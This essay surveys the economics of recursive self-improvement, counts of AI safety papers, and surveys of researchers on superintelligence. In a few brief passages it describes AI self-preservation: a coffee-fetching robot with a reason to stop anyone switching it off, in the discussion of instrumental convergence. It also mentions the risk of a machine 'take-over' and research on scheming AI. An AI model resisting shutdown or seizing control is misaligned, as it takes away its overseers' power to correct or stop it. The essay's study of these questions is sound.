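Economists had an early chance to take up the subject. In 1965, the year of Good's article, the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation* that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time". Yet he expected a "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found these two predictions hard to reconcile. He also found "remarkably little writing on Singularity" in modern macroeconomics. Some growth models from the 1980s allowed growth to speed up without limit, but economists had treated this as a curiosity. Nordhaus lists Hanson's 2001 model of growth with machine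 intelligence as an unpublished manuscript.

In Nordhaus's own model, firms produce goods with labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace one with the other, which is called the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital initially receives a third of all income and labour the rest. In the standard form of such a model, with an elasticity of 1.25, a 32-fold increase in effective capital per worker raises capital's share to a half, and another 32-fold increase raises it to two-thirds. The fast-growing part of the economy makes up more and more of the total, so total growth speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.8, a 16-fold increase cuts capital's share to a fifth, and better computers matter less and less.

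Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and technology that improves by 10% a year. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of a coming singularity in American data. Productivity growth had slowed to about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, and he found no boom that the official statistics had missed. Capital had not grown faster than output. The elasticity was too close to 1 to settle the matter. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising, but these were only weakly positive signs. At the recent rate, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, which is when growth passes 20% a year in the simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

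His tests improved on the AAAI panel's unexplained scepticism because anyone can repeat them with newer data. But they show only that the computers of 2014 were not transforming the economy. They could hardly have detected the effects of a superhuman machine, since nobody had built one. The model also leaves out Good's mechanism, by which better machines speed up the design of their successors. Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

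### Putting self-improvement into growth theory

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, included that mechanism. They let *A* stand for the level of technology, or of a machine's intelligence, and considered the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1+*φ*</sup>.

Here *φ* measures whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. If *φ* is 0.5 and *A* starts at 1, *A* reaches infinity after 2 units of time. If *φ* is −0.5, the growth rate halves by the time *A* quadruples, and there is no explosion. *φ* expresses Chalmers's proportionality thesis as a number that someone could try to estimate.

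Evidence from past research suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, which favours a low *φ*. AI might help if part of the trouble is that no human can learn everything already known. Aghion and colleagues compared research to fishing and wrote that, if the best ideas are running out, AI may improve the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

Economists were also concerned about bottlenecks. If the economy consisted of two equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of ½, making one of them infinitely productive would only double total output, because people would still need the other. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a real example. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

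Aghion and colleagues cited Good and Vinge, and credited Solomonoff with examining an explosion to infinity mathematically. His 1985 equations thus reached growth theorists 32 years later. The paper was part of the first conference on the economics of AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists.

By 2025 and 2026 economists were publishing on the subject regularly. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek concluded that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if they did no research. Automating research alone might not be enough, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that it could be enough when combined with a little automation in other sectors. In their simple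 simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

The best attempt to measure the process is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026). They estimated how much AI research speeds up when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would start to accelerate without more people or computing power if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%.

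The difference matters because it could determine whether gains in AI efficiency sustain themselves. Scaling studies suggest that a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that gain raises research productivity by about 1%, and if this yields another 1% gain in efficiency, the process continues. At 9% per point, the first gain yields only about 0.6%, the next about 0.35%, and the gains shrink until they level off at a total of about 2.4%.

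The 9% estimate, which has been rising, relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. It doesn't conflict with the six-year simulation, which assumes that AI already does all the software research. Cunningham and colleagues reply to Good that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that, in its model, AI researchers must become cheaper to run as well as cleverer, because otherwise their number stays fixed and growth slows.

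### Which field started first

The dates at which sustained research began are matters of judgement, but the order is fairly clear.

| Field | An early discussion | Start of sustained research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Turing, 1951 | Early 2000s, with AIXI |
| Philosophy | Bostrom, 1998 | About 2010, with Chalmers and his critics |
| Economics | Simon, 1965 | About 2017, with Aghion and colleagues |
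| Psychology and cognitive science | Hofstadter, 1999 | No clear start |

Philosophy's engagement could be dated to before 2010, since Bostrom had already published several papers on superhuman intelligence, but most of that work came from him and his institute. Either way, computer science was not unusually slow to respond. Explanations that apply only to computer scientists, such as embarrassment over AI's broken promises, cannot account for the similar silence among economists.

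The fields have since begun to draw on each other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Chalmers's article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside the growth theorists. Chalmers hoped academics would examine the structure of his argument. Economists are now doing so, though mostly with measurements of AI systems that did not exist when he wrote it.

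## Counts of published papers

Some researchers took superintelligence seriously, but showing how small a part of the field they were requires counting papers. Counts vary enormously by method, with one giving 445 papers on AI safety for 2019 to 2024 and another giving about 56,000.

### How people count papers

The figure of 445 comes from a keyword search. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of documents in Scopus, a large academic database, for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Their final set contains 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, which they describe as the most cited, so the search may have returned more. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses papers that use other words. Their set includes no documents from 2010, when Chalmers's article appeared, and only three from 2012, although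 the symposium on that article produced 26 replies that year.

A longer list of keywords finds more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, included "error correction" in their list and had to discard results about spelling correction. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they worked, groups scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by checking a random sample of papers from each cluster.

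Those eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million in all AI clusters. Clustering can find a relevant paper that contains none of the keywords, because its citations group it with papers that contain them, but it also includes irrelevant papers. In the largest cluster on robots that learn from people, about a third of the papers had no clear bearing on safety.

The figure of 56,000 comes from a trained classifier. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* explains how the Observatory, a data project at the same Georgetown centre, built it. Staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and labelled articles by hand. They then tested simple rules based on features such as keywords and publication year, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained the classifier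 on the rough labels. The classifier can combine many clues, but it also reproduces some of the rules' mistakes, and the Observatory calls its numbers estimates.

The newest method is to have a language model classify papers by their abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. A language model can recognise a paper about supervising AI whatever words the paper uses, but it may also count a paper as safety research when the abstract mentions safety mainly because the subject is fashionable. The instructions and the model's reasoning about each paper are public, so readers can check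 the classifications.

### Why AI safety is a poor stand-in for superintelligence

All these counts cover AI safety research, which overlaps only partly with research on superintelligence. Much of the work that Toner and Acharya counted is about adversarial examples, such as a stop sign that a computer misreads as a speed limit sign because of a few small stickers. That problem would need solving even if machines never became more intelligent than they are now.

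Some work on superintelligence doesn't count as safety research. Solomonoff's equations describe how fast an intelligence explosion might go, but not how to make it safe. The Observatory's definition covers research on getting AI systems to do their jobs with few harmful side effects in real use. It ordinarily excludes research agendas and studies of indirect effects, such as whether AI might eventually destabilise governments. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify. Chalmers's article would probably be excluded, and so might *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an agenda in which AI researchers turned philosophical worries about advanced AI into technical problems.

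The boundary with ethics affects the totals even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes alignment research as split into two largely parallel tracks. Safety researchers study deceptive systems and existential risk, while ethics researchers study present harms such as social bias. The Observatory includes work on bias in its total, but the conference classification puts it in a separate class.

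### The machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

The conference classification gives the clearest picture of recent growth.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
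| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, from 9 to 999. The total number of papers accepted by the conferences grew about 4.4-fold, so safety's share grew about 25-fold. The share is the better measure of interest, because conferences that accept four times as many papers will publish more on almost every topic. The missing NeurIPS papers will raise the 2026 count, but they may not change the share much, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

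Growth rates since 2019 are sensitive to small errors because they start from only nine safety papers. If the language model had missed three safety papers from that year, the true growth would be 83-fold in number and 19-fold in share. A comparison with 2023 is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers, and the share still rose more than fivefold in three years. More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention.

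Most of this work is about existing models. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 are on training models to behave as intended, and 783 are on attacking models or protecting them from misuse and attack.

Few of the 55,794 papers are specifically about machines that outclass their users. Scalable oversight, which includes debate and other ways of supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge, accounts for 164 papers, or about 0.3%. Agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, accounts for 27, or about 0.05%. Another 34 papers are on scheming and deception, 9 on control, and 8 on strategy and forecasting. The total is 242, or about one paper in 230.

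That total probably understates interest in superintelligence. A researcher may study interpretability because she fears that people will one day have to check a superhuman machine's reasoning, but never mention this in her abstract. Counting all 2,328 papers, however, would surely overstate that interest. The share of conference papers between 2019 and 2026 with some real connection to superintelligence was probably between 0.4% and 4.2%.

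The classification also misses work published elsewhere. Much AI safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and theoretical computer scientists have their own conferences. The figures are therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much work exists.

By 2026, safety research had spread well beyond the organisations set up to promote it, which matters for the complaint that academics in general ignored the subject. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the list tracked by the LessWrong post. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. The number without a verified link rose from four to 804. The list is incomplete and the search missed roughly 10% of affiliations, but errors of that size couldn't account for the change.

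### The Observatory's 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at only about 2% of AI research, much lower than 8.3%. It reports about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% over the period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2%, from about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022.

Despite its broader definition, the Observatory's overall share is no higher than the conferences', mostly because the two counts cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or 0.9%, were on safety. Over nearly the same years, the Observatory's share was about twice as high, as expected from its broader definition. The conference share did not pass 2% until 2024.

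The two counts also use different denominators. The conferences mainly publish research on machine learning itself. The Observatory divides by all English-language AI articles, including many that apply AI to other subjects. Medicine alone accounts for about 10% of them, according to the Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A doctor who trains a program to read X-rays has less reason to write about AI safety than someone who designs the underlying models.

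The Observatory has since updated its figures to cover 2019 to 2024. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors as 21% of the total, which makes the total about 56,000. For AI as a whole, the Observatory lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors as 25%, which makes that total about 1.84 million. Safety's share is then

56,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3%.

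The conference share for the same six years was 1.9%, so the broader definition again gives the higher figure.

Some of the apparent rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes in the data. In the previous edition, about 13,500 of the 45,000 articles (30%) had American authors. The new edition has only 11,829 such articles, even though it replaced 2018, a quiet year, with 2024, a busy one. Between editions, the Observatory revised its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields. The rise fits the steep growth at the conferences, but a single percentage point is weak evidence.

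### The years before 2015

The complaint of neglect is mostly about earlier decades, for which the evidence is much weaker. The keyword search by Azmi and colleagues found nine papers up to the end of 2014, one from 1995 and the rest from 2011 onwards. This is better evidence about the use of the phrase "AI safety" than about work on the subject, since Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about controlling intelligent machines without using the phrase.

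A more direct count comes from a cluster of papers on superintelligence, human-level AI, the singularity and the risks of AI. Toner and Acharya came across it in their search, but it didn't meet their criteria because most of it isn't technical. The cluster contains 1,268 papers, about one for every 1,500 in the AI clusters, and has grown steadily since 2010. Toner and Acharya estimated from a sample that 41% of the papers were relevant, give or take ten percentage points, or roughly 500 papers. The others included papers on public opinion and the philosophy of intelligence.

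This is probably the best available estimate of how much was written specifically about superintelligence by about 2020. It is rough, because clustering by citations can separate papers on the same subject. For example, a technical paper on AIXI might mostly cite work on learning theory and be grouped with that work instead.

Searching for "superintelligence" or "intelligence explosion" would be simpler, but someone would have to read the results, because a paper may use either term only to dismiss the idea in a sentence. The number of results could show roughly when the terms spread, but it would be a poor measure of how much research there was.

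Citations to Good's 1965 paper, which made the intelligence explosion famous, are another possible measure of interest in the idea. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophical works, lists Chalmers's article and a 2010 article on the meaning of life in a developing universe among those that cite Good. Such a list can show when philosophers took up the paper, but not whether computer scientists did. Totals also depend heavily on the database. PhilArchive lists 122 citations to Chalmers's article, while SciVal lists 427.

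Even a complete count of citations for every year would not show why people cited each work. Someone could cite Good's paper only for its theory of cell assemblies, for example. His 1970 article was briefly famous for what he let slip in it about his secret wartime work with Turing, and the first article to cite it for its discussion of superintelligence seems to have appeared only in 2012. Moravec's *Mind Children* is among the most cited works in the superintelligence cluster, but Toner and Acharya think many people cited it for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find perception and movement harder than abstract thought.

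### Human extinction and dung beetles

In August 2012, Bostrom used Scopus to compare the number of papers on human extinction with the numbers on subjects he thought less important, and found fewer on extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mentions dung beetles and snowboarding among these subjects, and objects that if a topic exists, somebody will devote their life to it.

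*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeated the comparison using Google Scholar in February 2019, and it held up fairly well. For papers published since 2018, there were 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding natural threats such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180.

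The result depended on small details of the search. Dropping the word "global" almost closed the gap, but only because insurers use "catastrophic risk" for things like hurricanes and droughts. Leaving out entries that Google Scholar had found only in citations cut the beetle results to 1,080 and put human extinction ahead. In a sample of the papers, the beetle results were about beetles, but many of the others had nothing to do with extinction.

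Bostrom was probably right about which subject had more papers, though the size of the gap depends on the search. Striking comparisons are also easy to find, because thousands of subjects have large literatures and some will seem trivial beside human extinction. The field has also changed since 2012. *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a summary of a 2025 review, describes considerable growth over the previous two decades.

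The number of papers on human extinction is a poor measure of interest in superintelligence, because it could include a paper on supervolcanoes but would exclude Hutter's papers on AIXI. Bostrom's comparison supports his complaint that academics neglected human survival, but it provides very little evidence of what computer scientists thought of machines cleverer than themselves.

### How many papers would have been enough?

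The counts support the claim that computer scientists did little work on superhuman intelligence for a long time. As late as 2022, the broad category of AI safety made up only 1% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences, so work specifically about superintelligence must have been much rarer. By 2026 AI safety was no longer a marginal subject at these conferences, though most of the new work was on existing models.

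The counts can't show that this was too little. The Observatory called 2% a drop in the bucket. The news outlet Semafor, reporting on the Observatory's first edition, also gave the opposite view, that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology. It asked how many papers on car safety existed before the Model T went on sale. Choosing between these views requires knowing how likely the danger was and whether early research could have reduced it.

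A share of the literature is also an odd thing to aim for. If twice as many doctors start publishing on AI and X-rays, safety's share of AI research falls, even though safety is no more neglected than before. Paper counts don't measure effort consistently either, since a trivial result counts as much as an important one. AI has also made papers much easier to write, so comparisons over time are getting harder.

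Chalmers's target avoids some of these problems because it is a number of people, at least a hundred or so. If the roughly 500 relevant papers in the superintelligence cluster appeared over about ten years, a hundred people could have produced them by each writing one paper every two years. By this very rough estimate, the world may have come close to his target by 2020, although many of those people were probably not computer scientists and few may have worked on the subject full time. But he chose a hundred for a 1% chance of a singularity within a century. People who think the chance is much higher would want far more researchers, and those who think early research is useless would want none.

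## Surveys of researchers

Paper counts do not show what researchers working on other things thought about superintelligence, but surveys can fill part of that gap. Respondents can say whether they think superintelligence is possible, when they expect it to arrive, or whether they know the subject or work on it. Only answers about knowledge and work measure engagement directly, but most surveys have been about arrival dates.

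### Michie's poll

Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing and Good who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, conducted the first known survey. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes how he tried out his questions at a small conference in Italy in June 1972. He then asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field how many years it would take to build machines with roughly adult human intelligence, and how great a risk there was of an eventual "take-over".

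Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give slightly different figures. They label them as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62 and are probably head counts, which would make the shares 29%, 31% and 40%. In both versions, about three in five expected human-level AI by 2022.

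About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie didn't publish a response rate, and his sample of 67 was small. Even so, his poll is better evidence about ordinary researchers than anything Turing or Good wrote. It shows that many people in the field had an opinion about machines taking over and that a good share of them were worried, though not that any of them did something about it.

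Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the arrival of human-level AI until 2005. For more than 30 years, almost nobody seems to have thought the question worth asking again.

### From "never" to 2040

In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked the 50th anniversary of the 1956 workshop. The audience, which included the workshop's surviving participants and a group of graduate students, voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never.

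The "never" vote is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks machines will outperform people at every job but will never feel embarrassed could reasonably have chosen it.

Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by asking about jobs. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they sent their questions to four groups:

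| Group | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
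| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought superintelligence, defined here as a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have bad or extremely bad long-run effects.

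The overall figures depend heavily on who answered. About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and the largest group were people committed to building general intelligence. The most cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream, and they were still far from dismissive. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 75% among all respondents, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21%.

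Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 30 people chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said there would never be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Unless the others skipped the second question, more than 20 people said nothing would ever help to build such a machine but still gave a date by which there would be an even chance of it.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had not taken part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 other non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. But three replies are weak evidence, because people who ignored an invitation, two reminders and a personal email may well be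 the sceptics.

### Etzioni's four boxes

In February 2016, Oren Etzioni pointed out at AAAI's conference that Bostrom presented no data. The next month, AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members honoured for their contributions to AI, and 80 of them (41%) answered. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. No respondent chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

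Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He combined the last two groups and wrote that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, which Etzioni interpreted as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also argued that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore climate change, since many of its worst effects are decades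 away.

They were right that the survey couldn't support the headline, because Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. His results were also consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. A typical respondent in the earlier survey expected high-level machine intelligence around 2040 and superintelligence some years or decades later, and so would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

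The category also doesn't establish that anyone should start preparing. It covers both a Fellow who expects superintelligence in 2045, for whom 2016 might be a sensible time to begin, and one who expects it in 2500. Etzioni treated everyone in the category as expecting it in the distant future, while Dafoe and Russell wrote as if many expected it closer to 2045. A few more answer options would have shown how many Fellows held each view.

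A response rate of 41% is good for a survey of busy scientists, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. Twenty Fellows said "never" and 113 didn't answer. The true share who would say "never" could be anywhere from 10% (20 of 193), if none of those 113 would have said it, to 69% (133 of 193), if all of them would have. It was probably not close to either extreme, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

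### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the longest series of surveys. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at either of two leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey expanded this to six venues. The questions have hardly changed, so the answers are easier to compare over time.

| Year | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Want AI safety research given higher priority |
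|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 70% |

Müller and Bostrom used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that matches a typical worker in most professions, which is roughly human-level AI. AI Impacts uses the same phrase for a machine that beats people at every task, which is close to a superintelligence. The dates from the two projects are therefore not directly comparable.

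Researchers' forecasts vary with the wording of the question, even within a single survey. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines would be better than humans at every task, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* an even chance of the first by 2047 but of the second only by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two should happen at about the same time, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and were working one out as they read the question.

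The survey also includes a version of Good's argument, that if machines do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, about half of the respondents who saw this question gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. In 2009, AAAI's panel had reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The panel was small and selected, so we can't tell from this comparison how far opinion had moved, but by 2023 the idea was plainly not a fringe belief among people who published at the main conferences.

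The best-known result is that the median respondent gave a 5% chance, or 10% in one version of the question, to human extinction or something similarly bad. Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more willing to answer. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, that many respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

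Her strongest evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, so it is hard to believe that campaigners produced the result. This doesn't rule out every bias. Women, who expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and the 85% of invitees who didn't take part may differ in other ways that nobody measured.

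Besides helping to defend the survey, that question is one of the few that measure engagement. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. That is still far higher than the share of conference papers on closely related subjects, which was about one in 230 from 2019 to 2026. Being interested in a subject takes less effort than writing a paper on it, but the difference suggests that paper counts miss a good deal of private attention and that little of this attention had led to published research.

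The 5% median among people who had given the subject little thought can also be read less favorably. Thousands of researchers estimated the probability of human extinction, though many of them had discussed the subject a few times at most.

### Knowledge, worry and the view from 2025 and 2026

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked directly at what researchers know. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency to seek self-protection and resources that Omohundro described in 2008. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

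Field's figures are the most direct evidence here of poor engagement, though they come from a small sample. They may also understate what researchers know, since someone can understand that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off without knowing the technical name for this. Still, most fields expect their members to recognise the basic vocabulary of a problem they consider serious.

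AAAI's 2025 presidential panel polled 475 people, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The panel didn't ask how soon they expected AGI, so the result doesn't show that experts consider it remote, although people have cited it as evidence that they do. Someone who expected AGI by 2032 through a new method would also have answered "unlikely". The phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also ambiguous. Developers have since combined larger models with longer trial-and-error training and teams of agents, which one researcher could call scaling and another could call a new approach.

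In the largest recent survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the team's conclusion in its subtitle, "Our survey suggests not." This contradicts Grace's results less than it seems to, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which she can already see. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, while those asked for a probability have to consider a risk they might never have brought up. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, which leaves even more room for bias than in Grace's survey.

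*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, the mechanism in Good's argument, as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The company researchers may have been repeating their employers' hopes, and they may also have seen stronger models than the academics had. The 25 interviewees were a selected group and can't represent the whole field.

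Researchers' concern had grown further by November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, a researcher can hold this view about policy without having worked on the problem.

### How the forecasts have fared

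Early forecasters were mostly too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years, but it took 40. Good guessed in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take 10 years. Most of Michie's respondents were wrong too, since no machine had reached adult human intelligence by 2022.

But Muehlhauser found that later writers often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has many other errors. Some early researchers were cautious all along. Claude Shannon, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, asked in 1963 what people would do if machines became smarter than us and started to take over. He thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.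 Shannon is therefore another exception to Bostrom's view that the pioneers didn't contemplate machines beyond the human level, though he discussed the possibility only briefly.

More recent forecasts have instead tended to be too late, and the error has grown. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what had happened since and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. Progress then sped up. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Lean's community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date.

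The December 2024 figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of predictions and reports that AI seems to have solved another Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, that the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected even slower progress, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

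Some forecasts were closer, and predicting a year ahead seems to be manageable at least some of the time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But forecasts for a test of hacking skills were 20 percentage points too low.

In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then an hour and a half. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. By Todd's account, AI passed three hours in April. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while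 the experts said 2030, so Todd's ranking of the two groups may not last.

None of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within 10 years, and they were right: that period ended in March 2026 without it. The other 15 years of the survey's 25-year horizon are still to come.

### Likely, but little studied

The surveys mostly rule out the explanation that researchers neglected superintelligence because they thought it impossible. Three in five of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, and three-quarters of Etzioni's expected superintelligence eventually. Only the 2006 Dartmouth audience included a large group who answered "never", possibly because of how the question was worded. There are no surveys from the late 1970s through the 1990s, so disbelief may have been common then, but it was a minority view before and after.

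Not everyone in a field has to work on something just because they believe it is likely. Most astronomers accept that a large asteroid could hit the Earth, but very few look for one. Nobody accuses the rest of neglect, because those few have jobs and telescopes for the search. Before 2000, some computer scientists expected very capable machines, but hardly anyone was employed to study the consequences.

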